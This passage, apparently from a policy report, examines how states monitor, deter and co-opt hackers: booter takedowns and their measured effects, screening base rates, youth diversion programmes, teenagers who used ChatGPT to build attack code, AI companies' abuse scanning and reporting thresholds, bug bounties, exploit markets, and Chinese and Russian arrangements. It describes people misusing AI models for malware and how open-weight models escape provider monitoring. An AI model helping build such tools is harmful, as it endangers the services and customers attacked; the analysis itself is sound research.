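An expert could test part of this dispute by sending the same user messages to the model with and without the disputed instructions and comparing how often the replies are obscene. Each message would need to be sent many times because the model's answers vary. If the rates were similar, it would be difficult to blame the instructions. A large difference would support the finding that the instructions mattered, but it would not settle what the developers intended or how much responsibility belongs to users who asked for sexual content. The appeal opened on 14 January 2026 at the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, which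 adjourned without a ruling so that it could hear technical experts.

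## Monitoring developers and warning them early

Johansen, Hutchins and Storm had all released their software before investigators first contacted them. Monitoring is meant to let officials act earlier, while a developer is still asking questions, testing code or looking for customers. Officials have to notice the project and identify the developer, then choose a response that suits how sure they are.

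### Where the first signal comes from

Open forums are the easiest place to look. People there ask for help, show off unfinished tools and advertise finished ones, though most of what they write is harmless. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) searched a year of posts on HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, for words linked to one kind of attack and to the police. They found 1,704 relevant posts by 714 people, many of them only discussing the news. Code hosts such as GitHub show the program itself, often with every earlier version, but only if the developer makes the project public. Someone who works alone and keeps quiet, as VoidLink's author mostly did, won't appear in either place.

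Informants and undercover officers can learn what people say in private. The FBI once ran the servers of DarkMarket, a criminal forum. Dutch police later took over Hansa, an illegal online market, and watched customers arrive from a rival market that other police forces had just closed. These methods work on groups because a group has to let newcomers in, but a developer with no partners or customers has nobody to inform on him. Undercover officers also risk encouraging a crime that would not otherwise have happened.

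Investigators can use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, to connect an account name to a real person. According to Vu and colleagues, investigators identified a seller of attacks in 2018 through his account with Cloudflare, a company that shields websites, and a linked Google account. But they need to know whose records to ask for. The grand jury that subpoenaed two software companies over PGP, for example, already knew which program it was interested in.

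Companies also report attacks on their own systems. These reports are more reliable than a suspicious forum post because an attack has happened, but by then the developer has finished the tool and used it.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000,000 developers are likely to release something seriously dangerous. Officials screen all the developers with a test, perhaps a program that reads public posts and code. It flags 90 per cent of the dangerous developers and only 1 per cent of the others. That means it flags 90 people correctly and about 10,000 incorrectly, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people flagged are of concern.

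Catching all 100 instead of 90 would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the huge number of harmless developers. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless developer in 11,000. Checking whether a test was that accurate would be hard, because there are so few known cases to try it on. Reviewing about 10,000 flags at two hours each would also take about 20,000 hours, or 11 people working full-time for a year.

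A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, 81 dangerous developers and about 100 harmless ones would remain flagged. But a test that uses the same public posts tends to repeat the same mistakes. Independent evidence is usually private, such as messages or payment records, so officials would have to examine the private records of about 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

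Officials can also start with a smaller group. If 10,000 people have accounts on a criminal forum, and 50 of the 100 dangerous developers are among them, the original test flags 45 of those 50 and about 100 others, so nearly a third of the flags are now correct. But officials miss the 50 dangerous developers outside the forum, who may well be more careful than those on it.

Monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A security researcher who asks how a piece of malware hides itself looks much like a criminal asking the same question, and may stop asking in public if doing so leads to a police visit. Reading more of what people write does not always make their intent clear, as in the case of Johansen's chat logs. If honest users leave a forum because they distrust the police, the police lose the people most likely to tip them off.

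### Choosing a response

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong, which is little for a warning e-mail but can be a great deal for an arrest. British police roughly followed this principle in 2015, after someone leaked the customer database of LizardStresser, a website that sold attacks. They arrested six people who had bought attacks and visited about 50 others who had registered with the site. Registering was not an offence, so the officers only told them that such attacks were illegal and could cause serious damage.

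A warning can do harm even when it reaches the right person, because that person now knows that police are watching. In September 2016 Israeli police arrested two men accused of running another attack service, vDOS. Later that month the author of Mirai, a program that hijacks devices and uses them to attack websites, posted its source code publicly on HackForums. In *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study of how police affect this market, Collier, Thomas and colleagues think the author released the code because they feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later attackers used Mirai against the internet company Dyn, causing outages at Twitter, PayPal and Netflix.

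### Sentences and takedowns in the market for attacks

LizardStresser and vDOS were booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Such an attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers typically pay $10 to $20 a month and need almost no skill. Researchers can count the attacks, so there is better evidence about policing booters than about policing most other software that worries governments. This evidence applies to lone developers only indirectly, since most customers never write a program and police can shut down a website but not a published file. But many booter operators started as customers, so warning a customer may also keep that person from becoming a developer.

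Many booters bounce their traffic off other people's machines. The attacker sends a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. Collier and colleagues used records from decoy machines that looked usable for such attacks. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth, the seasons and the Easter holidays. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, and matched the five they found to events.

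| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

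The large figure for the Mirai sentencing is misleading, because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time and attacks on France and Russia did not fall significantly. When a British court sentenced the operator of Titanium Stresser to 24 months in April 2017, attacks did not measurably fall, although customers had reportedly used his service for 1.7 million of them. Collier and colleagues conclude that sentences have no consistent effect, so prosecutors cannot count on one well-publicised case to deter everyone else.

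HackForums closed its booter section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. If that call caused a 13-week fall in attacks, the FBI achieved it with remarkably little effort. But the vDOS and LizardStresser arrests had come shortly before. In December, while attacks were still low, police in 13 countries also arrested 34 people and cautioned 101, so these effects cannot be separated using the data.

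The study's design also has a weakness, because the researchers found the dips first and then looked for explanations. There were more than a dozen police actions and court cases in under three years, so one or two could have coincided with a dip by chance. The differences between countries are more convincing evidence. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, which does not readily extradite suspects. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

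Police tried a much larger takedown four years later. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more. Vu and colleagues compared four separate counts of attacks. Some of them had helped the police test and rank booters beforehand. They found that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the December seizures but recovered within about six weeks. The May seizures had no clear effect.

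Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 reopened, half within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back. The reopened sites from the December operation drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, but attacks recovered, presumably because customers had found other sellers or methods. The six-week fall in attacks may also overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four counts of attacks fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

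The operation may have had a more lasting effect on operators who were already unsure. Twenty-three of the booters seized in December never returned, and one operator told customers that the income was risky and unsustainable. Other operators are harder to discourage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, several administrators arrested in a later Polish operation had run sites that American authorities had already seized.

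### Advertisements, decoys and mass warnings

Collier and colleagues studied an advertising campaign that the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) ran from December 2017 to June 2018. The agency paid Google to warn people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. It did not have to identify anyone or decide who was dangerous, because people's own searches triggered the warning. A false alarm, such as warning a journalist who was looking up the word, cost the agency a few pence and did the journalist no harm.

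Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American addresses, scaling both counts to equal 100 in June 2016. Both grew during 2017, with trend slopes of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American one rose to 6.8. British attacks stayed flat until August and then rose sharply. Vu and colleagues estimated that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

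This is good evidence, but it compares only two countries. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS in the same month that the advertisements began, although the fall linked to that case lasted only three weeks. The data also show where the victims were, not the attackers, so the researchers had to assume that British attackers mostly attack British targets. That assumption is reasonable for teenagers knocking one another out of online games.

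Later campaigns seem to have been less effective. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven European campaigns by comparing the change in attacks where the advertisements ran with the change elsewhere. Vu and colleagues describe the results as mixed and short-term. The wording of the advertisements may matter. In a Dutch experiment, Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that social messages attracted more clicks than traditional threats of punishment. However, they measured engagement, and people who click may still buy an attack.

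The NCA also set up fake booters before the December 2022 takedown. People who registered saw a warning instead of a menu of attacks, and officers visited a few of them at home. The fake sites received 7,001 visits in about two months, but interest had mostly faded after about a week. On HackForums, people began telling one another to avoid such sites. More users wrote about fearing arrest than five years earlier, when they had mostly mocked the skill of British police. These posts were few, but some customers evidently came to distrust the market, as the agency wanted.

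Police have since sent warnings on a far larger scale. In April 2026, 21 countries sent more than 75,000 e-mails and letters to people identified as booter customers, in an operation supported by Europol, the EU's police agency. They also made four arrests and took down 53 web addresses, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, adds that seized data identified millions of user accounts. A customer list solves much of the base-rate problem because everyone on it has at least approached an illegal service, but no such list exists for people who write exploits at home.

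### Enforcement across borders

Enforcement in one country may shift attacks to another instead of preventing them. In a 2008 paper, *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, the economist Ivan Png and two colleagues found limited evidence that enforcement reduced attacks at home, but strong evidence that American enforcement was followed by more attacks from other countries.

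The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty commits its members to punish hacking and to help one another's investigators. Using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007, Wang and Kim (2009) estimated in *Cyber Attacks* that joining the treaty cut attacks from a country by about 16 to 25 per cent.

Hui, Kim and Wang later examined denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to HKUST (2017), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacks fell by an average of 11.8 per cent in countries that enforced the treaty, and by as much as 68.7 per cent in those that enforced all of it. Attacks did not fall in countries that opted out of some provisions on cooperation, such as preserving computer data for foreign investigators. The number of victims rose in countries that did not enforce the treaty.

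The finding about cooperation suggests that attackers care whether police can follow them across a border. It is hard to be sure that the treaty caused the falls, because governments that join and enforce it may be improving computer security in other ways at the same time. The displacement also means that a country's own figures overstate the benefit to the world. Lone developers who give their software away have less reason to move their activity, but their users can come from anywhere.

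### Cyber Choices and Hack_Right

Many of the people police find through monitoring are teenagers. Britain's Cyber Choices programme, which the National Crime Agency runs with regional police units, tries to reach them before they commit a serious offence. A parent, teacher or police officer can refer someone, and taking part is voluntary. Officers explain what the Computer Misuse Act prohibits and point the young person towards courses, competitions and jobs that use the same skills.

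The Dutch programme Hack_Right, which began in 2018, is for young people who have committed a first hacking offence. Prosecutors can offer it instead of an ordinary punishment or alongside one. Participants learn where the legal limits are, do something to repair the harm, and may spend time with a security company that coaches them. Hack_Right reaches people later than Cyber Choices does, but police have much better grounds for thinking that those people need it.

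Both programmes suit teenagers who hack out of curiosity, since a legal competition can be just as satisfying. But there is little evidence on whether either reduces crime. Dutch researchers evaluated the Hack_Right pilot through interviews and case files. This was a sensible way to improve the programme, but it could not show how many participants would have stopped offending without it. Those who agree to take part may already be the most willing to change, and being caught may have frightened them into stopping.

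A proper trial would randomly assign eligible young people to the programme or to the usual response. If the programme cut reoffending from 20 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the pilot had, and a single country may need years to find that many suitable cases.

### A 15-year-old and a streaming service

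In July 2026 Tokyo police announced the arrest of a 15-year-old accused of attacking Bandai Channel, a Japanese streaming service. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* describes how he allegedly cancelled 46,812 customers' accounts in under four hours on 4 November 2025. He had found a flaw by studying the data passing between his computer and the service, and used ChatGPT to build a program that exploited it. The company blocked him, but he changed his internet address about 30 times and carried on. He has admitted the allegation.

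He had started programming at about the age of ten, and he found the flaw himself. According to Hiru News, he told police that he had also written the original code, and had asked ChatGPT to finish it in another programming language because his version ran slowly. The AI seems to have saved him time and perhaps spared him from learning that language. This is a less dramatic change than giving skills to someone who has none, but it may affect more people, since many teenagers can program a little.

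Monitoring probably could not have caught the 15-year-old who attacked Bandai Channel before he acted. He had no grudge against the company, and 3DM's *日本15岁黑客落网！攻击万代频道退订4.6万用户* (2026) reports that he did it simply because he could. Nothing in the reports suggests that he had discussed the attack on a forum or bought anything from a criminal. The police traced him through communication logs after the company asked for help.

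Three other Japanese boys, aged 14 to 16, left more of a trail. According to The Japan Times (2025), they admitted using a program that incorporated ChatGPT to take out mobile phone subscriptions in other people's names. They had bought the passwords they needed from someone on Telegram, where an informant might have noticed them. One said he wanted attention on social media. In another case, police sought a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on an internet café chain that may have exposed the data of 7.3 million customers. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that he, too, is suspected of using AI to make his program.

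A few arrests are not enough to estimate how much the number of people who can build attack software has grown, but growth would make the base-rate problem worse. Suppose AI increases that number from 1,000,000 to 5,000,000, while the number of people of concern only doubles, to 200. The same test would then correctly flag 180 people and wrongly flag about 50,000. About 1 flag in 280 would be correct, compared with 1 in 112 before, and officials would have about five times as many flags to check.

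### What AI companies can see

An AI company might have noticed the Bandai Channel program while its author was still working on it. Conversations with a model can show unfinished work in more detail than any forum does. Companies that run models on their own servers scan these conversations with automated filters, and staff review some of what the filters flag. The company can then refuse further help, close the account or tell the police.

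In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned someone, apparently based in Britain, who had used its model Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. The company also alerted its partners. Unlike the boy in Japan, this person seemed unable to write the difficult parts without help. The person's Claude account was probably the best evidence available, because it showed both the code and the plan to sell it.

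Most requests are much more ambiguous. Someone who asks a model to speed up a program that sends thousands of cancellation commands might be an attacker, or might work for the streaming service. If an AI company has 500 million users, a filter that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would flag 50,000 innocent people. Reporting them all to the police would make the few useful reports hard to find and give customers good reason to distrust the company.

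Companies therefore set a high threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might do so when its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. A teenager cancelling streaming accounts would fall far below this threshold. The threshold can also be too high even for the violence it was designed to address. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account for violent content but did not tell the police. The following February that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said that it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

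After such a case, companies face strong pressure to report more users. That may be right for threats of violence, where missing a case can lead to many deaths. Reporting is harder to justify for hacking tools, because the harm is usually smaller and many more innocent people ask about the same things. An on-screen warning or a temporary limit on the account would often be a better first step than calling the police. Either would work much like the NCA's search advertisements, and the company would not need to give anyone's name to the government.

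### Identity checks for cloud customers

Closing an account achieves little if the same person can open another under a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. To determine which customers were foreign, companies would have had to question Americans as well.

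The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on model training. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term and did not revoke.

Identity checks would mainly have helped investigators after an attack, by linking a rented machine to a name. They would not have shown what a customer was building. The reports on training would have shown more, but they were aimed at very large projects. A lone developer who rents one machine for an afternoon looks like thousands of other customers. A criminal could also use stolen identity documents or rent from a company in another country.

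None of these measures works on an open-weight model running on a home computer, because the prompts and answers never pass through a company that could scan them. The website that supplied the model may have a record of the download, but harmless users download the same file, and anyone can copy it from a friend. Police would have to wait until the developer posted something, sold it or attacked someone. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but a developer who expects to be watched may accept a slightly weaker model for the sake of privacy.

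## Recruiting, paying and directing independent hackers

Developers who expect the police to watch them may hide their work, but some will show it to an official who offers something in return. Governments co-opt developers by making such offers, which fall into four kinds.

| The state offers | It gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A job or grant | Skilled work over months or years | Cyber Fast Track |
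| A price for each finding | A flaw, to repair or to exploit | Hack the Pentagon, purchases of undisclosed flaws |
| Leniency | Help with investigations | The authors of Mirai |
| Permission to operate | Reports of flaws, or hacking on request | China's reporting rules, Russian criminals |

Unlike a grant or a bounty, leniency appeals only to someone who expects to go to prison, so investigators must build a case before offering it.

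### From the Senate to Cyber Fast Track

On 19 May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a hacker group from Boston, testified about the weakness of American computer systems. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998) lists them under online names such as Mudge, Space Rogue and Weld Pond. Mudge, who was 27, said that any of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. CBS News reported that security experts said such claims might be hyperbole. L0pht's argument that companies sold insecure products because failure cost them nothing has held up better. Little came of the hearing, and the Benton Institute's *A disaster foretold -- and ignored*, which summarises a later newspaper account, calls the aftermath a missed opportunity.

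The committee's chairman had asked whether foreign states might hire groups like L0pht, a question the National Security Archive (2019) considers prescient. American agencies also wanted to recruit such people. *Darpa's New 'Fast Track' Okays Hacker Projects in Just Seven Days* (Lim, 2011) describes the agencies' recruiting booths at hacker conferences. But government jobs don't suit everyone who writes security tools in their spare time.

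Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, later joined DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2011 he opened Cyber Fast Track, which paid individuals and small groups for short security projects. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Cyber Fast Track*, offered only firm fixed-price contracts, which pay an agreed sum regardless of how long the work takes. Developers kept the intellectual property in what they built, and Zatko promised to approve and fund projects within 14 days, according to eWeek's *U.S. to Fund Hacking Projects That Thwart Cyber-Threats*. Lim reported that approval took about seven days by November. Zatko planned to fund 20 to 100 projects a year at "considerably under $1 million", as Route Fifty's *DOD is looking to fund a few good hackers* (2011) quotes him.

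These terms removed obstacles that still keep small suppliers out of most defence work. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study that drew on about thirty interviews, explains that a company bidding directly for such work may need security-cleared staff and audited accounts, neither of which a hobbyist has. A fixed price also means the developer need not keep the detailed records of hours and costs that other contracts require.

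Between August 2011 and April 2013, DARPA's Cyber Fast Track programme received 550 proposals, 90 per cent of them from people who had never worked with the government, and awarded 135 contracts. Threatpost's *Groundbreaking Cyber Fast Track Research Program Ending* called it a huge success. It is less clear whether the programme made anyone less likely to release something dangerous, since a person who applies for a grant to build defensive tools was probably not much of a threat beforehand. Zatko never promised that it would. *Less Code Is Better Code, Says DARPA*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he told hackers the programme was "not a recruiting pitch".

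### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016 the Defense Department tried paying hackers for results instead of time. Its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, invited outsiders to attack five public web pages. Lemos (2016) reports in *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities* that participants had to pass background checks to qualify for rewards.

The Department of Defense counted 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports in its pilot contest, with the first report arriving after 13 minutes. Only 138 of the reports described a real flaw that nobody had already reported. The pilot cost $150,000, and about half of that went to the hackers. Claims Journal (2016) reported that one hacker earned the maximum of $15,000. The department fixed every valid flaw within about a month of the contest's end.

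The average bounty therefore came to roughly $540 per valid flaw, and the total cost to about $1,090 including running costs. Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that hiring a security firm in the usual way would have cost more than $1 million, in remarks that the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations* reproduces. He also said that just over 250 people had submitted a report. More than four in five participants thus submitted nothing, and many of the rest earned nothing for their time, which is a large part of why bounties are cheap.

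Reviewers also had to read the bad reports, rejecting seven or eight for each useful one. The department paid a contractor, HackerOne, to do much of this sorting. The proportion was similar in a later reporting programme for civilian agencies, which received 7,058 submissions in 2023, of which 1,094 were judged valid, according to The Record.

A bug bounty like the Pentagon's gives the developer money and public credit, and gets the flaw fixed. AI companies have since offered similar rewards for jailbreaks. However, the Pentagon's background checks and modest payments limited who would take part, because a criminal with a valuable exploit would be unlikely to submit to vetting for a few hundred dollars.

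### Selling flaws to governments

Intelligence agencies and police forces pay much more for flaws they intend to use. A former White House cyber official quoted by DeSombre Bernsen said a researcher unfamiliar with the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and a government might eventually pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. These prices can't be compared directly with a bounty for a mistake on a web page, because an exploit for a widely used product can take six to 18 months of full-time work. But they help explain why bounties don't attract every skilled researcher.

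Middlemen take most of the difference. To sell directly, a developer needs a government contract or the name of the right official, and foreigners generally cannot hold the American security clearances that many contracts require. Sellers without that access go to a broker, who may sell to another broker, until the exploit reaches a company with a contract. The government may therefore buy the work of someone it would not have been allowed to hire, without learning who that person is.

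Income from selling exploits is irregular, because a software maker can fix the flaw before anyone buys the exploit. Some companies avoid this problem by selling a year's access to everything they find for a flat fee. Even so, one former company founder told DeSombre Bernsen that most researchers leave the profession within a decade.

An exploit can stay in circulation after a government buys it. The seller may also have sold it to another government, or someone else may find the same flaw independently. The buyer usually can't tell whether either has happened.

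### Keeping a flaw or revealing it

An agency that acquires an undisclosed software flaw can use it for spying or report it to the maker. American agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a review whose charter the White House published in 2017. Officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and what intelligence they would lose by disclosing the flaw. If they keep it secret, they are supposed to reconsider the decision every year. The process generally favours disclosure, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*.

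The public has few figures to check that against. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that officials disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 the makers then fixed. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the number of flaws that officials reviewed appears only in a classified report, so the public cannot calculate what share they disclosed.

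Some flaws never reach the review. DeSombre Bernsen writes that every flaw sold to the government goes through it unless an agency obtains a waiver for a pressing national security need. But in 2016 the FBI bought a way into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, reportedly for about $900,000. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the tool, not the technical details. A seller who wants to keep selling the same exploit has good reason to insist on such terms.

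The main objection to buying flaws is that everyone who uses the product stays exposed. The usual example is EternalBlue, the leaked Windows exploit behind the 2017 WannaCry outbreak. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) cites WannaCry and NotPetya, another destructive outbreak that year, to illustrate the risks. The National Security Agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft. The example is imperfect, because the agency seems to have developed the exploit itself rather than bought it, and Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry. But many victims hadn't installed the patch, and they might have done so if it had come out five years earlier.

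Defenders of the practice reply that a kept flaw often does no harm because nobody else finds it. Much of the disagreement about keeping flaws is over how often somebody else does, and estimates differ. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of about 200 exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used public records for browsers, phones and other software and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. If the rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25 per cent on RAND's estimate and 56 to 67 per cent on the other.

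Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that police turned to hacking tools partly because encryption kept them out of suspects' phones. Supporters can also argue that breaking into one phone is a narrower intrusion than weakening encryption for everyone, as the export rules of the 1990s did. But the flaw police exploit remains in everyone else's phone, so hacking is the better option only if the agency uses the flaw sparingly and discloses it soon.

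AI makes it harder to justify keeping software flaws secret for years. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI finds let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Rediscovery rates from 2017 are therefore probably too low. If outsiders found half of the remaining secret flaws each year, about 3 per cent would still be secret after five years. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the American review process has to change as a result.

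Ofonagoro reports a related argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that software makers may use AI to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The few good exploits left would then become more expensive, and the people who could still find them would have more bargaining power.

The US government has announced an AI-powered clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to software flaws. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that officials had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

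### The authors of Mirai

Paras Jha was a student at Rutgers University in New Jersey when he, Josiah White and Dalton Norman created Mirai. The program searched the internet for cameras, routers and similar devices, tried a short list of factory passwords, and took over any device that accepted one.

After the source code appeared on HackForums in autumn 2016, other people could run attacks without its authors. Several added new passwords or new ways to break in. In November, one modified version attacked home routers in Germany and knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

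The journalist Brian Krebs, whose site Mirai had attacked, named Jha and White as the likely authors in January 2017. All three men pleaded guilty that December, and Jha also admitted attacking the Rutgers network, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. By then they were helping the FBI. Prosecutors credited them with helping in the 2017 takeover of Kelihos, another network of hijacked computers, according to Packet Storm's *Mirai Botnet Creators Praised For Helping FBI, Won't Serve Prison Time*. They also helped blunt a new type of denial-of-service attack and assisted researchers investigating a possible state hacker.

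In September 2018 a judge in Alaska sentenced each of the three hackers to five years' probation and 62½ working weeks of community service. They also had to pay $127,000 in restitution and give up a significant amount of cryptocurrency, according to Fox Business' *3 hackers get light sentences after working with the FBI*. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of the men's "extraordinary cooperation" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* stated that the sentence required them to keep helping the FBI. A New Jersey court later gave Jha six months of home confinement for the Rutgers attacks and ordered him to pay $8.6 million.

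The arrangement benefited the FBI. It could not recall the code, but it gained three people who knew how such networks operated and had strong reasons to help. However, other young hackers might learn from it that more serious offenders can receive larger sentence reductions, because someone with rare skills or well-connected friends has more to offer investigators than someone who merely rented an attack. Courts accept this in many kinds of crime because the help can prevent further harm. The practice is easier to defend when the defendants plead guilty publicly and carry a criminal record, as they did here, than when officials quietly drop a case in exchange for work.

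### China's reporting rules

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies doing business in the country to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, explain that the rules also restrict independent researchers, who may not publish details of a flaw before a repair is available without coordinating with the product's owner and the ministry, and may not publish code that demonstrates the exploit. Researchers may keep working, but because a company must pass on the flaws they report to it within the same 48 hours, the state learns of most of what they properly report, usually before a repair exists.

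Officials soon showed that they expected early notice. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used software component, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for not reporting the flaw to the ministry as well.

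Cary and Del Rosso found that China's industry ministry passes reports of software flaws to the police ministry and the national emergency-response centre. The centre shares the flaws with partner organisations, including a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency.

The intelligence ministry also runs its own database, to which 151 companies contribute. Its rules require a company in the top membership tier to employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws each year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the quotas for all tiers and calculated that the 151 companies must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Nobody outside the ministry has counted the actual submissions.

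What happens to the flaws afterwards is harder to establish. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence ministry delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. After the 2021 rules took effect, a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial equipment, which had listed a few hundred a year, published only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer said it had reported flaws in its own products to the Chinese system but received no reports in return. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concludes that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The evidence supports that conclusion well but does not show what share of the reported flaws is used in attacks.

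A reporting law brings in many flaws cheaply, but it cannot make anyone look hard for the best ones, so the state still has to offer its best hackers money and prestige. According to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, China depends on a relatively small group of elite civilian hackers to find the most valuable flaws. Since 2017 the government has kept Chinese researchers away from foreign hacking contests, where they used to win large prizes for flaws that the makers then fixed. It has also supported contests at home and funded research.

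The rules have made coordinated disclosure more dangerous for everyone else. A researcher who warns a company about a flaw before publishing it is normally protecting the company's customers. But if the company must pass the warning to a government, an intelligence agency might exploit the flaw before the company fixes it.

### Criminals whom Russia tolerates

Russian agencies often get help from criminals by not arresting them. The clearest public evidence is a March 2017 American indictment over the theft of information on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. It charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing criminal hackers. One hacker, Alexsey Belan, had escaped to Russia after his arrest in Europe on an American warrant. Prosecutors alleged that instead of detaining him, the FSB officers used him to get into Yahoo and helped him avoid detection. He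 allegedly also searched users' mail for gift cards and credit card numbers for his own profit. An accomplice in Canada, Karim Baratov, pleaded guilty to breaking into individual accounts for the FSB.

In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), Tim Maurer classifies states' relationships with hackers by how much control the state has. Under *delegation*, the state gives hackers tasks and supervises them. Under *orchestration*, it gives money, tools or encouragement to hackers who share its aims and lets them decide the details. Under *sanctioning*, it knows what hackers are doing and could stop them, but chooses not to.

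An American contractor who writes exploits to order is an example of delegation. Maurer's main example of sanctioning is Russia, where criminals have long assumed that the police will leave them alone if they attack only foreigners. The Yahoo case apparently began that way and became delegation once intelligence officers started choosing targets. Evil Corp, a Russian group that stole money through banking malware, seems to have followed a similar path. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had tasked the group with attacks and espionage against NATO members.

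Orchestration works best when the state has a popular cause. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an official at the Ukrainian defence ministry phoned the security entrepreneur Yegor Aushev to ask for help. Aushev posted an appeal, and thousands of volunteers had signed up by nightfall, according to the Atlantic Council's *Resilience first*. No bounty programme has recruited skilled people that quickly, but volunteers who join for a cause may choose targets the state wants left alone.

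A state that gives hackers fewer orders can more easily deny responsibility, since international law generally attributes private people's acts to a state only if it directs or controls them. But it also has less say over what the hackers do. These criminals profit from victims the state never chose, and foreign governments may retaliate against it anyway. The state can easily withdraw its permission, though. In January 2022, when Russia still wanted something from Washington, the FSB arrested members of the ransomware group REvil, whom it had apparently been able to find for some time.

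Democratic governments cannot copy this openly, and even if they could, the harms would outweigh the benefits. The hackers' crimes would still hurt people, and officers would depend on the same people they were supposed to investigate.

### Who accepts the offer

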